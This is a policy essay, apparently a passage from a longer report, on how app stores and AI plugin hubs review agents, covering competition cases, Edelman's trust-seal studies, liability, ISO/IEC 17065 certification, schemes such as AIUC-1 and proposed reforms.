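Apple earns a large income from the App Store and, Gurman estimates, roughly as much from its search deal with Google. Quintet points out that both could shrink if people ask an agent to do what they used to do by opening an app or searching the web.

The effect depends on what the agent does. Apple takes no commission on train tickets, so it wouldn't lose any to the travel agent. But each fare the agent looks up may replace a web search that would have earned advertising money for Google, part of which goes to Apple. An agent that edits photos or plans workouts could replace apps that charge monthly subscriptions, on which Apple takes a commission.

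Both companies also make their own assistants. Gurman reports that Apple is working on an agent that could browse the web and carry out tasks, but it may not arrive before late 2027. If Apple opens its store to outside agents before then, it will be reviewing competitors to its own unfinished product. Google's assistant, Gemini, already operates some apps through the screen. Google Play's ban on autonomous use of the accessibility interface has a sound security reason, but it also protects Gemini from competition.

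Regulators and courts have found that Google and Apple used their control of a platform to their own advantage. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for placing its own shopping service above rival ones in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. In March 2024 the Commission fined Apple, which sells its own music service, more than €1.8 billion for stopping competing music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The Apple decision was based on unfair terms rather than self-preference as such, and Apple appealed it.

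The US Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024, alleging among other things that Apple had used its review guidelines to hold back "super apps", which contain many small programs and would make it easier to switch to another brand of phone. Apple denies breaking the law. An agent that deals with the railway, the bank and the mail company for its user would similarly make switching easier, because the user could take it to any phone.

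A court finding from April 2025 bears more directly on the worry that platforms use safety as a pretext. In a case brought by the games company Epic, a federal judge had ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to payment pages outside the App Store. She found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed, partly by designing warning screens to discourage people from following links to those pages. The screens would have looked like security advice to customers.

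None of these cases was about a store refusing an AI agent, but they give outsiders good reason to examine such refusals. A refusal can still be right even if it serves the platform's interests. It is more convincing if the platform holds its own assistant to the same rule, or tells rivals what they must prove to get the same access. The EU's Digital Markets Act similarly requires the largest platforms to let rivals use the same operating system features as their own services, and permits security restrictions only if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified.

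A platform can reasonably argue that it knows its own assistant's code and can switch the assistant off within minutes, but has to take an outside developer's word about a server. That justifies asking more of outside developers, but not keeping the requirements vague.

### Reputation as a reason to be strict

Apple and Google argue that the simple model leaves out what matters most to them, customers' trust in their devices. Apple sells around $200 billion worth of iPhones a year, so a scandal that reduced those sales by a thousandth would cost it $200 million, several times the most it could have earned from the apps in the January report.

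Some evidence supports this argument. In 2023 an appeals court in the Epic case accepted that Apple had genuine security and privacy reasons for its restrictions, and that the restrictions helped set the iPhone apart from Android. The low share of unwanted apps that Kotzias and colleagues found on Google Play also supports it, as do the stores' many rejections, since some of the rejected products would have made the stores money.

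Reputation protects customers best against harms that they notice, blame on the platform and can avoid by switching platforms. The owner of a phone with hidden spyware doesn't notice it. Someone whose face appears in a fake nude may never have used the store that sold the app. A traveller with a ticket for the wrong day will probably blame the agent's developer, and is unlikely to buy a new phone over it. An agent could make 1,000 such mistakes a day, each costing a different person $80, and do $80,000 of damage a day without ever causing a scandal.

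Apple also depends on its reputation far more than a skill hub does. A free hub sells no phones and may have little money to lose in a lawsuit, so it could bear almost none of the harm. OpenAI is somewhere in between. Its own assistant carries out a plugin's actions, so people are more likely to blame OpenAI when something goes wrong.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Approval can even become a bad sign. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied the seals that some websites displayed to show they were trustworthy. Using data on about half a million popular sites, Edelman compared the list of sites certified by TRUSTe, the company behind the best-known seal, with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a firm that used automated systems to sign up for mailing lists, install downloads and record which sites sent spam or spyware.

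SiteAdvisor rated 50 (5.4%) of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Edelman found a smaller difference among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, however, about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with about 0.17% of trustworthy sites.

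Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the seal attracts the shops that least deserve it. A seal helps a dubious shop much more than an honest one that customers already trust. A strict certifier would turn the dubious shop away, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. It also earned a fee only when it granted a certificate. It had reportedly withdrawn two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member.

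Customers should eventually learn to ignore such a seal. Edelman suggests that many learn slowly, so the good sites that join first build a reputation that later, worse sites profit from. The share of TRUSTe-certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The historical figures depend on the assumption that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

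TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion after an early version of the study appeared. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both statements were true, certified sites could still be worse than average, depending on which sites applied. TRUSTe could have defended itself better by pointing out that it certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor mostly measured spam and harmful downloads. But a shopper who saw the word "trust" probably wouldn't have drawn that distinction. Edelman also disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

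A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few cases the advantage could be due to chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, built up a backlog, and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants, while the laxer certifier carried on.

App stores mostly avoid adverse selection. On an iPhone, honest and dishonest developers alike generally need Apple's approval, so approval doesn't particularly attract dishonest ones. Adverse selection is more likely with marks that developers can choose to seek, such as a "verified" badge, a paid security review or a place in a skill hub. A developer with no reputation needs a badge far more than a well-known company, which can publish a skill on its own website without one.

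The risk is greatest when the platform also relies on what developers say about themselves. Apple and Google base age ratings on developers' own answers, and the Tech Transparency Project found 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors. If a hub gave a "safe for payments" badge to any agent whose developer gave the right answers, some unsafe agents would probably get the badge.

Advertising has a similar effect, because a platform earns money each time it promotes a product. A later version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), found that advertisements on leading search engines were more than twice as likely to lead to untrustworthy sites as the ordinary results for the same searches. A store that sells the top place in its search results for "travel agent" should therefore check the agent it places there more carefully than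 the rest.

### Who pays for the harm

If the travel agent buys the wrong ticket, the user bears the loss first, because the railway has made a valid sale. The user can try to recover the money from the developer, whom Apple's terms make solely responsible for the app. But a developer that is a shell company or a student is unlikely to be able to pay.

Suing the store is harder. In the US, several of the claims over the fake cryptocurrency wallet failed because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms.

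In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters to Apple and Google that named 13 nudify and face-swapping apps and gave the companies 28 days to remove them and cut ties with their developers. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) explains that Chiu's argument is about payments because platforms have already won the argument about hosting. TechSpot reports that Chiu accuses the stores of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales by processing payments and taking a cut. If courts accept this, taking a commission on such sales would expose a store to liability.

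In May, a coalition of 55 organisations, including the US privacy group EPIC (2026), asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both stores. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's sexualised images, but they sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rather than the stores, as Sherman notes.

Section 230 was written to cover information that somebody else provides, but agents also take actions, such as buying a ticket or deleting an email. The platform may have helped carry out those actions. When a ChatGPT plugin makes a bad booking, the developer wrote the tool, but OpenAI's model selected it. A court could well treat OpenAI as more than a host, and the same may apply to Apple when Siri acts inside another company's app.

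The EU's new rules on defective products are due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and cover the loss of personal data, so a person whose agent deleted a mailbox might have a claim. They don't cover purely financial losses such as a wasted fare. An online marketplace is liable only if it presented the product in a way that leads consumers to believe the marketplace itself supplies it, and then failed to name a responsible company within a month of being asked.

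In the model, a platform that had to pay for all of the harm would refuse the $3,000 product because of its $10,000 expected cost, even if users valued it at $50,000. Edelman suggested instead that certifiers should be liable for their worst mistakes when they have not taken reasonable care. A store could then admit useful but imperfect agents as long as it checked them properly. To apply that rule, a court would have to decide how much testing counts as reasonable care for an agent that reads mail and spends money.

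## How store approval compares with formal certification

Other industries have an established way to decide how much testing is enough. A regulator, industry body or other organisation writes a certification scheme that sets out what a product must do. A certification body checks products against the scheme, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. In Compliance Magazine's *ISO/IEC 17065* describes this arrangement and gives ENERGY STAR, the US efficiency label, as an example of a scheme.

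ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for certification bodies. It sets rules for how certifiers must behave so that other people can rely on their certificates, but it doesn't define what makes a product such as an AI agent safe. The current edition dates from 2012, and the German standards institute DIN (2026) has published the final draft of a new one.

Even a perfect check does nothing for people who get the product another way, so the first thing to compare is coverage.

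### Agents that pass no store

Apple reminds developers whose apps don't suit its store that "there is always the open Internet". The travel agent's developer could offer the agent as a website instead. No store would review it, and users would lose little because the model and the tools run on a server anyway.

| How the agent reaches its user | Who checks it first |
|---|---|
| Website | No store |
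| Mac app from the developer's own site | Apple, with an automated malware scan |
| iPhone app from outside the App Store | Apple, with a lighter review called notarization |
| Android app installed directly | Google increasingly checks the developer's identity; Play Protect scans for malware |
| Agent that a firm builds for its own staff | The firm, if anyone |
| Private MCP server connected to ChatGPT | The user or the workplace |
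| Skill from SkillsMP or skills.rest | Nobody at the hub |
| The platform's own assistant | The company that made it |

OpenAI tells developers to submit a plugin only if they want it to be public. For private use or use within one workplace, developers connect the MCP server directly. Such a server could read the same mail and book the same trains as a reviewed plugin. A firm's security team may examine it more closely than OpenAI would, since the team can ask for the code, but a small firm may have no security team.

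Hubs that don't scan skills can be large. Yang and colleagues report that SkillsMP, one such hub, indexes over four million skill files, though many are probably copies. They found about 85,000 skills on ClawHub, which runs three scanners. Li and colleagues report that a campaign in July 2026 stole login keys from developers' machines and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

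The most awkward gap in store review is that it does not cover a platform's own assistant, even though that assistant often has more access than any outside agent. Siri is part of iOS, so Apple does not submit it to the App Store, and ChatGPT's built-in tools do not go through the plugin directory. Rival platforms provide a partial check. For example, OpenAI has to submit ChatGPT's iPhone app to Apple.

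Nobody seems to have measured what share of agent use passes through a store. In the 2019 phone data, Google Play supplied 87% of app installs. The share for agents is probably much lower, because many run in browsers and on desktop computers.

### Apple's lighter check

On the Mac, notarization is an automated scan. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* says it "is not App Review". If the scan finds no known malware, Apple issues a digital ticket that lets the app open normally. According to Apple's *Notarization*, the company can later block an app it had cleared by issuing a revocation ticket.

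On the iPhone, notarization also involves human reviewers. Apple introduced it in the EU in 2024, when the Digital Markets Act required the company to allow other app stores, and later in Japan. Apple's *Changes to iOS in Brazil* says that Brazilian users can use other stores from iOS 26.5. Apple seems to expect more places to follow. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that in June Apple replaced the place names in its guidelines with "some markets".

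Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* lists what reviewers look for. An app's description and listed costs must be accurate. The app must work without serious bugs and not promote physical harm. It may not spread malware, download executable code or secretly collect sensitive data. Apple stops an installed app from launching if it finds known malware in the app.

Notarization, the lighter check, leaves out most rules about content and business. Apple's *About alternative app distribution* warns that notarized apps may contain pornography or hate speech. Under the guidelines before June 2026, notarization also omitted the requirement that chatbots filter objectionable material and let users report it, and the rule that only organisations may offer cryptocurrency wallets, which is meant for products like the fake wallet in the Diep case. Apps also didn't have to show that they had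 permission to use another company's service, so a travel agent that used the railway's site without permission could pass.

The two checks apply similar rules to an agent's conduct, though. Both cover hidden features, downloaded code and third-party AI, and App Review has few other rules about what an agent may do.

The larger difference comes after installation. Apple says it can't help people who have trouble with scams, privacy violations or refunds in apps from outside its store, and it leaves further review to each marketplace. A marketplace could be stricter than Apple by listing only agents that an outside laboratory had tested. But Apple gives companies seven ways to qualify to run a marketplace in the EU, including a financial audit, venture funding or a million installs a year, and none of them concerns reviewing software. Marketplaces must also meet continuing requirements.

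### Seven requirements, one by one

IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) lists the clauses of ISO/IEC 17065 so that a certifier can mark which ones it meets. Apple and OpenAI have never claimed to meet these clauses, but comparing store approval against the list shows where it falls short of the standard.

A certifier must test products against specified written standards and, on request, provide any necessary explanation of them, written by impartial and competent people. Apple and OpenAI meet these requirements in part by publishing their rules. But Apple calls its guidelines "a living document" and warns that a new kind of app may lead to new rules at any time. A certifier must also consider only matters within the certificate's scope. Apple judges safety, design and payment methods together, so neither an approval nor a rejection is a finding about safety.

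The second requirement is a defined object. A certificate identifies the certifier, the client, the date and exactly what the certificate covers. An App Store page gives a version number and a date, which mostly define an ordinary app. For the travel agent, the page would also have to identify the model, the instructions and the code on the server. Even a skill, which is only a folder of files, is hard to define. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill may run inside a sandbox in one Anthropic product and with the user's full privileges in another.

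Stores fail the third requirement, an impartial assessor, outright. The standard bars a certifier from being the designer, manufacturer, installer, distributor or maintainer of the product, and stores distribute apps. Apple couldn't solve this by moving App Review into a subsidiary, because the ban extends to companies under the certifier's control. The standard does allow many other business ties. As In Compliance Magazine explains, it deliberately requires impartiality instead of complete independence. It also requires a mechanism, usually a committee, that no single interest dominates and that can go to the authorities if the certifier ignores it. Apple and OpenAI describe nothing similar for their reviews.

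Formal certification also bars anyone who carried out the tests from deciding on the certificate, because a tester may have grown attached to the product or want to clear a queue. Neither Apple nor OpenAI says whether it separates the two jobs. If second reviewers spent two minutes on each of Apple's 378,000 weekly submissions, they would need 12,600 hours a week, the work of 315 people. Limiting second reviews to agents that can spend money or delete files would take far less time.

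When a product carries a certifier's mark, the certifier must continue surveillance after approving it. OpenAI comes closest to this by regularly scanning plugin servers, but the scans compare tool descriptions, not what the tools do. Apple's *App Review* says the company reviews every update developers submit, which leaves out changes on a server. A certified company must also report relevant changes "without delay", including a new owner or a modified product. If stores adopted that rule, the travel agent's developer would have to tell Apple about a new model or a sale of the business. A dishonest developer wouldn't report these changes, but Apple could then penalize the failure to report without proving harm.

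When withdrawing approval, stores have more power than certifiers but follow less procedure. A certifier that confirms a fault can attach conditions to the certificate, narrow it, suspend it or withdraw it, and must correct the public record. But it can only remove its mark, and the shop may keep selling the product. A store can end the sale within minutes. OpenAI reserves the right to do so "at any time and for any reason without notice", and past users can't learn what was wrong from a listing's removal alone.

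Stores handle complaints fairly well, at least those from developers. The standard requires a public procedure in which the people who decide had no part in the original certification. OpenAI tells rejected developers which checks they failed and lets them appeal by replying to the email. Apple also accepts appeals, and invites developers to suggest changes to its guidelines. Neither company says that someone uninvolved in the original review will decide the appeal. Users can report a harmful plugin to OpenAI, but OpenAI doesn't promise in its developer rules to tell them the outcome.

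The accreditation body backs all seven by examining the certifier, and other accreditation bodies regularly examine it in turn. App stores have no equivalent, so outsiders have to take the stores' word for how review works.

Formal certification can still fail badly. The French company PIP, whose quality system the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's highest court, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never had the implants inspected. PIP had in effect pulled a bait-and-switch on its certifier. Likewise, better procedures alone would not help an app store that never looks at the travel agent's server.

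### Badges, codes and age checks

Some arrangements already combine a store with outside checks. The App Defense Alliance, founded by Google in 2019 and now part of the Linux Foundation, sets security tests for apps and authorises laboratories to run them. Developers who passed could show an "independent security review" label on Google Play. Since 2025, Google has also given a "Verified" badge to some VPN apps, which route a phone's internet traffic through another company's servers. To get it, an app needs a laboratory assessment, at least 10,000 installs and 90 days on the store. The waiting period makes the badge less useful to fraudsters who want quick credibility.

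The laboratories test security features such as how an app stores passwords and encrypts its connections, so an agent could pass every test and still follow malicious instructions in an email.

The Alliance's tests for online services may matter more for agents. Google requires many outside services that read Gmail messages through their own servers to pass a yearly security assessment. If the travel agent's users have Gmail accounts, this check would apply whether they found the agent in a store or on a website. The company that holds the data can therefore check agents that no store reviews, although it too checks the service's security and not the model's judgement.

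The UK government instead wrote rules for the stores. Its voluntary code of practice, published in December 2022, asks stores to vet apps for security, give developers clear feedback and let users report malicious apps. Stores should remove an app within 48 hours of verifying that it is clearly malicious. That deadline would have made little difference to UltraMob, which stayed up for months because Apple hadn't recognised it as malicious. Outsiders can judge stores against the code, but no accredited body certifies that a store follows it.

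US states have gone further, though on a narrower subject. Utah in March 2025 and Texas in May 2025 passed laws requiring app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A federal judge issued a preliminary order blocking the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect, finding that it probably violated the right to free speech. The judge compared it to making every bookshop check every customer's age. Texas appealed.

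These laws give stores a public duty to check the customer, but not the product. Knowing that a user is 15 helps only if the agent's age rating is right, and stores base ratings largely on what developers tell them.

### Schemes for agents and their makers

The scheme closest to product certification for agents is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Auditors review an applicant's policies on data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. Certified companies must repeat the tests every quarter to keep their certificates. AIUC also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a reason to avoid certifying bad ones. But it benefits when more companies buy certificates, and it writes the standard and approves the auditors.

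The US standards agency, NIST, doesn't certify agents. It began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026 and has asked for comments on how to secure agents and how they should prove their identity and authority. That work could eventually give stores a shared list of what to test, which they now lack.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company usually does the assessment itself, though some systems need an outside body. A system must be assessed again after a substantial modification, which is stricter than anything the stores require for changes on a server. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The travel agent would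 probably not count as high-risk.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers companies, not products. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Apple is not among these companies. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

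| Scheme | What it examines | Use to a store |
|---|---|---|
| App Defense Alliance | Security of an app or online service | Already in use; says little about an agent's decisions |
| AIUC-1 | One company's agent and how the company runs it | The most direct; a store could require it for risky agents |
| NIST's agent work | Nothing yet; it develops voluntary standards | Later, as a source of tests |
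| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, mostly by self-assessment | From December 2027, for a minority of agents |
| White House accord | Controls inside six large companies | Background on the maker of the model |

Apple accepts drug dosage calculators that a regulator has approved, and it requires some software for smart-home devices to have a certificate from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group. Apple could similarly require agents that make payments to pass an outside test, so it would not have to certify them itself.

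### Should stores do the job at all?

The practical argument for stores is that they already exist. Apple reviewed more than nine million submissions in 2025, and the App Store has over a billion users. No body that certifies agents works at close to that scale. A certifier would also have to persuade developers to apply and customers to care, whereas developers who want to reach iPhone users have little choice but to go through Apple's review. Stores can also act against a dangerous product immediately, while a court case or a new law may take years.

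Relying on stores also gives private companies a great deal of power. Even notarization, meant as a baseline check, has affected competition. Tsai's *Posts Tagged “Notarization”* records that in mid-2024 Apple used it to block UTM, an app for running other operating systems, and then Epic's rival games store, which Apple temporarily allowed a few days later. Epic said Apple had objected to buttons that looked too much like those in the App Store. Confusing buttons can mislead people, but they are far less serious than malware. A developer quoted in *FSF EU Notarization Complaint* raises a more everyday problem: after more than seven years, notarization still makes releasing software harder and less reliable.

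Brazil's competition regulator investigated Apple's exclusive control of iPhone apps after the online retailer MercadoLibre complained in 2022. It concluded that this control had artificially blocked competitors, according to iThinkDifferent's *Apple Opens iOS to Alternative App Marketplaces in Brazil Today*. Apple settled in December 2025 and agreed to allow other app stores. Apple (2026) argues that the changes create new privacy and security risks, which it has tried to reduce. Both the regulator and Apple can be right, because competition weakens Apple's power to exclude bad agents as well as rivals.

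The other danger is false reassurance. If a government adviser or a company's buyer treats an App Store listing as proof that an agent is safe, a fault may go undetected because no one commissions the test that would have found it. The danger would be smaller if stores made clear that approval covers only what they checked.

On balance, it makes sense for stores to enforce safety requirements, but not to be the only judges of whether an agent meets them. A store can reject an agent that lacks an outside test report far more easily than it can test the agent itself. For this to be fair, the requirement has to apply to the store's own assistant too, and small developers need a test they can afford.

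### Four repairs

Stores could adopt much of ISO/IEC 17065 without becoming certifiers. The standard, ISO's *Conformity Assessment* (2012), notes that many of its provisions may be useful to assessors who are not independent third parties.

One proposal is to tie approval to a version. The store would record the package, model, instructions and list of tools it tested, and remove the word "approved" from the listing when any of them changed. The agent could keep running, so security fixes would not have to wait. But if the travel agent changed once a week and each review took Apple's average of 1.5 days, the current version would lack approval about a fifth of the time. If it changed every day, each version would be replaced before its review finished. The label would then be missing so often that people would ignore it, so minor changes would need an exemption. Changes to server code would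 remove the label only if the developer reported them or gave the store a way to verify the code.

Stores could also publish their error rates. A store could make a single overall rate look low by testing itself on crude malware, so separate miss rates for copied malware, hidden functions and prompt injection would be more useful, together with the false alarm rate and the number of tests. Outsiders can already measure some of the scanners that skill hubs use, but Yang and colleagues had to leave out the three on skills.sh because they run only as remote services whose workings are closed. Error rates for those scanners, and for human review at Apple or OpenAI, have to come from the company or from someone it gives access to.

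It would be harder for a store to make its figures look better than they should if an outside body, rather than the store, sent the reviewers hidden test products. Airports have long used such tests. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, which a count of confiscated items would not have revealed. If a store missed 20 of 100 test products, its true miss rate for products of that kind would probably be between 13% and 29%.

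Apple currently expels developers who trick its review process, so researchers would need its permission before submitting test products. The store would have to agree without learning which submissions were tests. To avoid any risk to users, the testers could withdraw each product after the verdict but before publication. They would also need accounts that looked real, which the store's identity checks make difficult unless a separate team helps. These problems seem solvable, and this repair would add the most to what outsiders know. But stores have little reason to volunteer, because the first results might be embarrassing.

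The easiest fix is a label listing what the store did and didn't check. For the travel agent, it might read: "Malware scan passed on 3 June. Eight tasks tested with a sample mailbox. Server code not examined. Resistance to hostile emails not tested." Most people wouldn't read all of it, and some would still take it as a seal of approval. But a company choosing an agent for its staff would learn which tests it still had to run, and a developer whose agent had passed a harder test would have a way to show it. The store would have to display the last two sentences as prominently as the first two, and it may be reluctant to.
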